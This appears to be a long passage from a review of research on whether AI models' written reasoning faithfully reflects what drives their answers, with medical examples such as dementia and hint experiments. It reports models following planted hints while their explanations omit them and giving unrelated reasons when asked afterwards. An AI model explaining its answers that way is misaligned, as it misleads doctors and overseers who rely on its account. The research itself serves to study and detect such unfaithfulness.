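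| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had called important. A changed answer after removal is therefore weak evidence that these models used the concept. For the other three, removal changed the answer more often than rewording did. The difference was largest for the distilled reasoning model, at 19 points, so its cited concepts seem to matter the most. The comparison isn't exact, because rewording alters the whole question and may introduce errors.

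Some of the removals are also hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Two of the five concepts the researchers count as removed, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew. Neither appears in the printed case summary, so it is unclear what the researchers took out.

Afolabi and colleagues report no tests that make harmless edits or repeat the same question, so even their causal density of about 0.10 may include some changes unrelated to the missing fact. They do cite earlier evidence that blanking out text affects models much as other ways of hiding it do, and they suggest trying a neutral placeholder in future work.

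#### Facts that the model could do without

A model that used the facts it cited can still have low causal density. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the boy's case, the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the abnormal neutrophils would both suggest the syndrome. A doctor who weighed all three findings would probably make the same diagnosis if any one were missing, and could still honestly list all three as reasons.

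Removing several facts at once would help separate redundant facts from ignored ones. Afolabi and colleagues mention this as a next step and describe their results as a lower bound on causal influence.

The paper describes the experiment as removing reasoning steps, but the experiment removed facts from the question. The model then wrote a new explanation for the altered question, so the experiment does not show whether the original explanation influenced the answer. To find that out, researchers have to edit the explanation itself.

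### Measuring what mattered and what the model cited

Experiments that remove only the cited facts cannot detect the influence of facts that the explanation leaves out. For example, they would miss any effect of the words "language clinic", which never appear in the trace. Matton and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every fact in the question, whether or not the model cites it. They call these facts concepts, because one fact may span several phrases, and compare two numbers for each.

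The first number is the concept's causal effect on the answer. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to the original question, and *P*′(*y*) the probability after the researchers edit the concept. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) × log(*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*))

The sum runs over the possible answers. If there are several edited versions, the researchers average the results.

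Suppose a model diagnoses the semantic variant in 90% of runs and Alzheimer's disease in 10%. If an edit changes the split to 50% and 50%, the effect is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). If the edit changes it to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.04, and if the split stays the same, the effect is zero.

The second number is the effect that the explanations imply. It is the share of explanations, for both the original question and the edited versions, that present the concept as a reason for the answer rather than only mention it in passing.

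Faithfulness on a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between how much each concept influences the model's answer and how often the explanations cite it. It is close to 1 if the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely, near 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if they tend to cite the less influential concepts.

#### Results on medical questions

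Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 MedQA questions about patients. GPT-4o listed 314 concepts in the questions and, for each concept, wrote a version of the question without it. For these questions, the researchers only removed concepts rather than altering them, because the significance of a slightly different test result can be hard to judge. They collected 50 responses to every original and edited question, or 17,200 per model, and GPT-4o then judged which concepts each explanation presented as reasons.

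Fifty responses give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, and about ten concepts per question give an unreliable correlation. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that combines information across questions. It assumes that concepts of the same type, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size, and that a language model is about as faithful on one question as on another.

| Model | Faithfulness on MedQA | 90% interval |
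|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

All three scores are positive, so the explanations carry some information about what influenced the answers. The intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-3.5 was more faithful than the two newer models.

The method can produce high scores where we would expect them. Matton and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes. Five of these had a clear answer in the text, such as which of two people stayed in the car, and every model scored 0.95 on those five.

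#### The patient who was alert and oriented

One medical question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses both fluids and hospital meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment, and all of them usually picked cognitive-behavioural therapy, a talking therapy.

| Concept removed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude: share of explanations citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations citing it |
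|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is alert and oriented | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| She refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |
| Her blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| The hospital notes that she is anorexic | 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 | 100% |

When the question omitted that the patient was alert and oriented, Claude's usual answer changed to inpatient psychiatric treatment. None of its explanations cited her mental state. A reader would conclude from them that the answer depended heavily on her blood pressure and pulse and not at all on her alertness, when roughly the opposite was true.

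The influence may be medically reasonable. Matton and colleagues note that a patient who is alert and oriented may be less likely to need inpatient care. The explanation was still unfaithful because it left this reason out.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. The word "anorexic" seems to have had almost no effect, although the question is about an eating disorder. The models could probably infer the disorder from the patient's refusal of food and what she says about her weight. Claude's explanations correctly cited the disorder, but citing it lowered their correlation score.

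Faithfulness is also hard to measure when effects are small. GPT-4o gave much the same answers whatever the researchers removed from this question, so no concept had an effect above 0.04. Its score of 0.13 therefore depends on tiny differences between concepts, and the 90% interval runs from −0.37 to 0.58. Small effects could lower the measured faithfulness of any model that answers with high confidence.

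The best evidence from this method is therefore a large effect that the explanations omit, not the overall score, because redundancy can hide an effect but can't create one. In another question, a man with a very low body temperature has spent the night in a cold apartment, and the model has to say which of his drugs caused his condition. Removing the cold apartment from the question had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, more than three times that of any other concept, yet only 16% of its explanations cited the apartment.

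A badly edited question could produce a false effect of this kind. Matton and colleagues checked 50 medical questions that GPT-4o had edited and found errors in 10%. They say they checked the edits behind each of their published examples more carefully.

### Adding a cue that points to an answer

Researchers can also add information to the prompt that should not affect the diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes, they know the added information caused the change and can check whether the explanation mentions that information.

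In their second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the models would follow a pattern in the position of the correct answers. Each model saw three solved examples in which the correct option was always B, then answered a new question in which the correct option was B or another option. In the control condition, the examples kept their original order.

| Model | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, correct option at B | Accuracy, correct option elsewhere | Wrongly chose B |
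|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% |

The pattern did not make the models more likely to choose B, although Turpin and colleagues had found that effect in older models. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models are more robust, or that MedQA questions are too easy for the pattern to matter. No explanation mentioned position. For GPT-5 and Claude, this omission is consistent with faithfulness, because position does not seem to have influenced their answers.

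The result for Gemini is less clear. Its accuracy was 17 points lower when the correct option was at B than when it was elsewhere, and the 95% intervals for the two accuracies do not overlap. The researchers were looking for the opposite bias. Gemini may have been avoiding B, and if so, its explanations did not mention this.

#### A hint in plain words

The third experiment used a much stronger cue. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the question, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer. The hint named either the correct option or a wrong one.

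| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, correct hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 99% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Adding a one-line hint cut accuracy by 65 to 74 points. This drop is far too large to be due to unstable answers, so the hint must have caused most of the wrong answers. GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations for those answers never mentioned the hint. What this omission proves depends on further assumptions, but a doctor who read only the explanation could not tell that the hint had determined the answer.

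Claude's acknowledgement rate of 51% covers all 100 questions with a wrong hint, including those where it resisted the hint. The rate was almost the same on the 80 questions where it followed the hint, which it mentioned on 41 of them. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

Claude's acknowledgement rate was zero with correct hints. It may mention a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with its own assessment, since a correct hint changed its answer on only 11 questions. If so, its explanations would be least informative when the hint agrees with that assessment, though the hint also matters least then.

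The acknowledgement rates come from software that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" or "the hint suggests" and excluded phrases such as "despite the hint". The software would miss indirect mentions, so Afolabi and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. But it also counts sentences that report what the hint suggests without admitting that the hint influenced the answer. The researchers checked samples by hand and found no disagreements with the software.

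### Hints across seven models

A single, very direct hint says little about subtler influences. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, used seven types of hint on 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions. The hints were

- an appeal to a clinical guideline
- a suggestion from the user
- highlighting of one option
- information from a doubtful source
- a clue in structured text that accompanies the question
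- scoring instructions that favour one option
- a reference to the model's own earlier response.

Each type had two versions that pointed to different options. Including the plain question, every item had 15 versions, and seven models produced about 189,000 responses in total. One was HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical model trained on GPT-4o's traces, and several others were general reasoning models.

Ji and colleagues counted a case as sycophancy when the model switched to the hinted option after choosing another one without the hint. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether the reasoning explicitly mentioned the hint, and people checked some of its judgments.

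The definition of their faithfulness score is ambiguous. Suppose a hint changes 20 of 100 answers and the model mentions the hint in 15 of those 20 cases. The printed formula divides by all 100 answers and gives 15%, so a model that never changed its answer because of a hint would score zero. But a caption in the published version describes the score as a conditional probability, which would mean dividing by the 20 changed answers to get 75%.

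The scores are best read as acknowledgement rates among the answers that changed, because the printed formula doesn't fit the results. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84% and also resisted hints better than average, but under the printed formula it could score 84% only by giving in to them at least 84% of the time.

On this reading, GPT-4o mentioned the hint in about 20% to 30% of the cases in which it switched. Average acknowledgement fell below 10% for clues in structured text and for references to an earlier response, but appeals to a guideline lowered it only slightly. Citing guidelines is normal in medical reasoning, so a model can mention one without seeming to admit that it relied on a hint. References to an earlier response also rarely changed the answer, so their low acknowledgement rate may be based on few cases.

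The gap between QwQ-32B and the models tested by Afolabi and colleagues could partly reflect how much text the models were allowed to write. Ji and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini were limited to explanations of two to four sentences. A longer trace has more room to mention the hint. The studies also used different hints and different ways of detecting a mention, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

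#### Accuracy and medical training

Accuracy without hints ranged from 78.2% for QwQ-32B to 82.8% for GPT-4o. Ji and colleagues combined acknowledgement of hints and resistance to them into a safety score. They found a correlation of −0.53 between safety and accuracy, which they describe as a trade-off. With at most seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of the acknowledgement results because it often wrote no explicit reasoning.

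They also warn that medical specialization does not make a model safe, because HuatuoGPT-o1 had a low safety score despite an accuracy of 82.6%. The warning is reasonable, but the results do not show that medical training caused the low score. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model that they group with the medical ones, also scored low. A fair test would compare HuatuoGPT-o1 with the same model before its medical training.

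### How physicians and lay readers rated the answers

In their fourth experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate all 90 of the models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a public forum for medical questions. The raters did not know which model had written each answer.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
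| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
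| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians saw clear differences among the three models in accuracy and completeness, but the lay people trusted all three about equally. For GPT-5, lay trust was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings (*r* = 0.03), though it rose with their ratings of logical consistency (*r* = 0.50). GPT-5's more accurate and complete answers were also harder for lay people to understand. For Gemini, trust rose with both accuracy and consistency. Each correlation is based on 30 questions, and the researchers calculated 45 correlations, so a few may be due to chance. Raters in both groups agreed only moderately with one another.

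The physicians' scores measure how good the answers looked, although the paper calls them measures of faithfulness. The models were instructed to answer concisely, so there was often little reasoning to assess. The physicians gave all three models nearly the same score for logical consistency, although Claude had mentioned about half of the wrong hints in the previous experiment and the other two had mentioned none.

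## What it means when a model does not mention a hint

In the hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini followed most of the wrong hints and never mentioned any of them. Researchers disagree about whether omitting a hint makes an explanation unfaithful or only incomplete. They also count mentions differently, which changes the results a good deal.

### The case that silence shows unfaithfulness

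In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (July 2025), Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning cannot explain its answer without further checks. Much of their evidence comes from hint tests. When a hint changes the answer but the trace gives other reasons, they call the trace "actively misleading" because it describes a decision process that did not produce the answer.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in about 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and contained an invented intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get that value.

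Barez and colleagues expect such omissions to persist in larger models. A language model computes many things in parallel, but a written explanation can follow only one line of reasoning at a time, so it tends to leave out some of what influenced the answer.

A concern in medicine is that models may rely on spurious correlations and then produce plausible explanations. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook knowledge. The justification could help a doctor check that diagnosis, but it could also lead the doctor to trust the model too much, and it would hide any systematic error. The language-clinic case follows the same pattern.

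Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical factor, so leaving out a hint that changed the diagnosis makes an explanation unfaithful even if everything in it is true.

### The reply: incomplete is not the same as false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any explanation in words has to compress the model's computation, so it will leave things out. They argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, though they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

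The study tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on general knowledge and reasoning questions. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked one option. Part of the work was repeated with Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The results at first matched the usual finding, in that when a small model switched to the hinted answer, its trace omitted the hint in about 80% of cases or more.

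Zaman and Srivastava then checked whether the traces that did not mention the hint had contributed to the answer. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer changed across all question sets combined, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Professor's opinion | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 38% | 16% | 48% |
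| Llama-3.2-3B | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 51% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9% | 0.2% | 37% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 27% | 12% | 61% |

Traces that did not mention the hint (silent traces) often contributed to the answer, but how often depended on the model and the hint. With the metadata hint, replacing Llama-3.3-70B's trace changed only 1 of 659 answers. The figures for Llama-3-8B are less reliable because about nine in ten of its silent traces were empty or otherwise unusable.

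Another test checked whether the model's answer changed after it was trained to forget a reasoning step, one step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable traces in every setting contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The standard is lenient because one such step is enough for the whole trace to count as faithful.

#### How a hint can act through the trace

A hint, like the rest of the case, can influence the answer directly or through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava separated these two effects by combining inputs and traces from different runs.

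Suppose that the referring doctor's note in the dementia case suggests Alzheimer's disease. Without the note, and with the trace the model wrote without it, the probability of an Alzheimer's diagnosis is 10%. If the researchers add the note but keep that trace, the probability rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. They then remove the note and insert the trace that the model wrote when it could see the note. If the probability is now 60%, the indirect effect is 50 points. Only the trace can carry this effect, because the note is no longer in the input. (The numbers are invented.)

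With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with metadata hints and smaller with black squares. But with metadata, Qwen-3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have acted mainly by the direct route.

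These results count against the view that traces omitting the hint always justify an answer the model has already chosen. They do not show that a reader can tell from such traces how the model reached its answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a trace treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which helps the model reach the hinted answer. A careful reader could notice the strange step but could not learn from the trace why the model took it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the same process, in which hidden information nudges choices during the reasoning while the text remains plausible.

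#### More attempts at an explanation

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 traces per question and, among those that followed the hint, estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention it. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. For the metadata and black-square hints, more attempts barely raised the chance for most models. They take the steep rise with the professor hint as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since more attempts would not help a model that could not give the real reason.

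But the rise could reflect chance. In the single-attempt experiment, gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor in about 18% of the cases where it followed the hint. If each attempt independently had an 18% chance of a mention, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.82¹⁶, or 96%. For metadata, the single-attempt rate was about 0.5%, which would give only 8%. Random mentions with different base rates would therefore produce much the same difference between the curves. Either way, a doctor usually reads only one trace, which may not mention the hint.

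### Omission and misstatement

An explanation can be unfaithful by omission, when it leaves out something that influenced the answer, or by misstatement, when it gives a reason that had no influence or denies one that did.

In the dementia case, the doctor's note might lead the model to give more weight to the hippocampal atrophy and so diagnose Alzheimer's disease. A trace that cites the atrophy but not the note would then leave out one cause but correctly report another. If the model would have followed the note whatever the hippocampus looked like, the same trace would give a false reason. A standard hint test scores both cases the same because the trace doesn't mention the note in either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the hippocampal finding as well as the note and see whether the diagnosis changes.

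Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence alone does not show which of these happened. But leaving out a decisive cause is a serious failure. A doctor who believed the trace would expect the same diagnosis for the same scan without the note, and would be wrong. Compression is a weak excuse for leaving out a colleague's opinion, which takes one sentence to mention. It is a better excuse for leaving out diffuse influences, such as thousands of similar cases in the training data, which may be hard for the model to put into words.

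Barez and colleagues now accept part of this distinction. When a model uses an unstated shortcut, such as a memorised pattern, they describe its trace as "lossy, not false" and potentially useful after validation. They cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of misstatement. The researchers asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the reasoning trace a reason to leave out an obvious choice. One insertion was an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of lists without an insertion and in 7% to 44% with one, depending on the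 model and the kind of reason.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left out that choice. When the inserted reason was plausible, Qwen3-235B gave that reason in 71% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-8B in 14%. When it was a declaration of hatred for humans, the rates were 18%, 5% and 1%. The models often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as covering a range of fields. The trace contained the real reason, so the misstatement was in the later reply. A doctor who asks a diagnostic model to explain its answer afterwards may get a less faithful account than the original trace.

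### Hints in twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger hint test, on 12 reasoning models from nine families. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from general academic tests, so the results are not specific to diagnosis. Each question appeared without a hint and with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option:

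- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this option before
- a reordering that put the option first
- an answer key in the metadata
- a statement of which answer the automatic grader expected
- an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access.

Young counted a case as influenced if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. The five hints given in words produced 10,276 such cases. Some of these changes came from unstable answers rather than from the hint.

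With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. Young concludes that training methods matter more, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of training.

The traces also mentioned hints far more often than the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 influenced cases that included the reordering hint.

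| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers left out a hint mentioned in the trace only 24% of the time. Depending on the model, a doctor who reads a short summary may therefore learn much less than one who reads the trace.

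Young describes the gap as suppression, but the word search doesn't show why it exists. The traces are usually much longer than the answers, so a hint word is more likely to appear in them, including by accident. One of the search words for the hint about an earlier answer was "consistent", so the phrase "consistent with Alzheimer's disease" in a diagnostic trace would count as a mention of that hint.

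### Different judges, different rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging whether the same 10,276 traces acknowledged a hint. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Having three language models vote on the traces that no pattern matched raised the rate to 82.6%. The third method gave 69.7%. It used Claude Sonnet 4, which was told to judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, so a passing mention did not count.

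The gap depended strongly on the hint.

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

(The overall rate for patterns alone may be wrong. The rates that Young gives for the separate hints average about 82%, not 74.4%.)

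For the professor hint, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement where Sonnet did not in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in 2. A typical trace among the 883 includes the professor's suggestion, a statement that the model then analysed the problem carefully, and the conclusion that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the analysis as independent.

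Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for causal faithfulness. In these cases, the model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Counting mentions would classify that claim as an honest admission.

The choice of judge also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to check which judge was more accurate.

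Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 100 traces. It agreed with the labels on 80, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that it found about 5 of the 16 real acknowledgements and wrongly flagged about 9 other traces. Its estimated acknowledgement rate would therefore have been 14%, close to the true 16%, even though most of its flags were wrong. The researchers repeated their tests of silent traces using only those without any hint words, and their conclusions held.

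### One hundred hinted cases

Suppose researchers give a model 100 dementia cases in which the referring doctor's note wrongly suggests Alzheimer's disease. The model never gives that diagnosis without the note, but switches to it in 40 cases when the note is included. The traces are as follows (all numbers are invented).

| What the trace does | 40 cases that switched | 60 cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
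| Says that the note influenced the diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| Mentions the note but claims to have decided independently, or rejects it | 14 | 30 |
| Does not mention the note | 16 | 30 |

The acknowledgement rate could be any of these:

| What counts | Out of all 100 cases | Out of the 40 that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of the note | 54% | 60% |
| An admission that the note had an influence | 10% | 25% |

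If the doctor sees only a summary, and just 4 of the 10 admissions appear there, the rate among the switched cases falls from 25% to 10%.

The 25% is the most useful of these figures for judging causal faithfulness, since a model that did not follow the note has no influence to report. It still needs a control, because some switches may have had other causes. If a harmless extra sentence also makes the model switch to Alzheimer's disease in 4 cases, the note probably caused only about 36 of the 40 switches. The rate would then be about 28%, assuming that all 10 acknowledgments are among those 36.

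The same problem may affect the results of Hao and colleagues. Their averages seem to include every list with an inserted reason, even lists that still contained the obvious choice. With plausible reasons, DeepSeek-R1 kept that choice in 44% of its lists. If it never disclosed the inserted reason in those cases, its disclosure rate among the lists that dropped the choice would be about 63% rather than 35%. For reasons that expressed hatred, the same correction raises the rate only from 5% to 7%.

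### What a hint test shows about a diagnostic model

If a hint changes a model's diagnoses much more often than a harmless edit does, the hint influenced them. If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, a doctor can't learn about that influence from reading it. This shows that the explanation leaves out something important, but not that the findings it cites had no effect. To test whether those findings had an effect, researchers have to change them or the trace.

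*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests that traces may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if they leave out some influences on its answers.

A high acknowledgement rate supports only a narrow conclusion. As Barez and colleagues note, a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other important causes or include steps that had no effect. Rates also vary so much between hints that a good result for one is weak evidence about another. A model might always acknowledge following a doctor's suggestion but never mention that the words "language clinic" influenced its diagnosis. To find out how the clinic's name affects the model, an evaluator has to vary that name.

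If the model does not use the hint, not mentioning it is no evidence of unfaithfulness. The test then shows that the model can answer without relying on that hint, which is good for accuracy, but it shows almost nothing about whether the model's explanations are faithful.

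## Tests that remove or alter reasoning steps

Researchers can test whether the findings in a trace influenced the answer by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. They leave the case unchanged, whereas Afolabi and colleagues blanked out facts in the question.

### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that most later work adapts. Their model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote traces of about four sentences for questions from eight multiple-choice tests. They then changed the traces in four ways:

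- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the remaining steps. A model that ignores its trace will give the same answer.
- They had a language model paraphrase the start of the trace without seeing the question. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information that readers can't see.
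- They replaced the trace with dots. A gain over answering directly would suggest that the model benefits from the extra computation, whatever the text says.

The dots did not help, and paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy. The other two results depended on the task. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three science tests. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Models seem to rely less on a trace when they can already answer without it.

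Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to know how the model reasoned, so their tests can rule out particular failures but can't confirm that a trace is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a way to check such tests. Researchers edit two copies of a model so that both give the same answer to a question about France's capital, but for different reasons. One copy now treats Berlin as the capital, and the other treats London as the capital. A good test should match each explanation to the right copy.

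A trace, like a heatmap, can show the real reason for an answer without influencing that answer. So even if the answer stays the same after every edit to the trace, the trace may still be faithful.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model reaches the same answer from that step alone. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead defines necessity by replacing a step with a corrupted version, and treats sufficiency as a property of the whole trace.

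Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied both tests to 16 models. They told each model to think step by step, split its reply into sentences and dropped any shorter than 15 characters. For a reply with *n* sentences, they asked for the answer *n* times with one sentence missing, *n* times with only one sentence present, and three times with the sentences in random order. Their score is

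score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

where necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. A score near 1 suggests a chain in which the model needs every step, as in a long calculation. The method needs no access to a model's parameters and costs one or two dollars per model and task.

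The six tasks included judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorting news by topic, and answering medical questions (MedQA). The table gives the results for SST-2 and GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
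| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.0 | 98.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.2 | 96.9 | – | – |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2 | 89.7 | 6.5 | 40.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
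| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5 | 17.8 | 82.3 | – | – |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps. They count o4-mini and the two R1 models as trained this way. They also point out that Grok-4's reasoning mode, which also writes long traces, had lower necessity on reviews than its ordinary mode.

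The grouping doesn't support that conclusion well. The two R1 models are distilled versions, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other models on R1's outputs, without adding a reinforcement learning stage. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it by the behaviour they wanted to explain.

Other researchers have found that far fewer steps are necessary in similar models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that at most 8.9% of steps were necessary in any of four reasoning models, including a distilled R1, and that none were necessary for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. The rates were similar for models trained by reinforcement learning and by distillation. Differences in how the researchers split the traces could explain some of the gap between 9% and 91%, but hardly all of it.

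#### Signs of unreadable answers

The o4-mini figures are suspicious. Both tests leave the question in the prompt, so a model judging a review can still read the review. Even a model that guessed would match its earlier verdict about half the time, yet o4-mini did so in only 1.6% of the sufficiency tests. Many replies were probably blank, or the software couldn't read them. If the software counted these as different answers, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency, which is the pattern of a high score.

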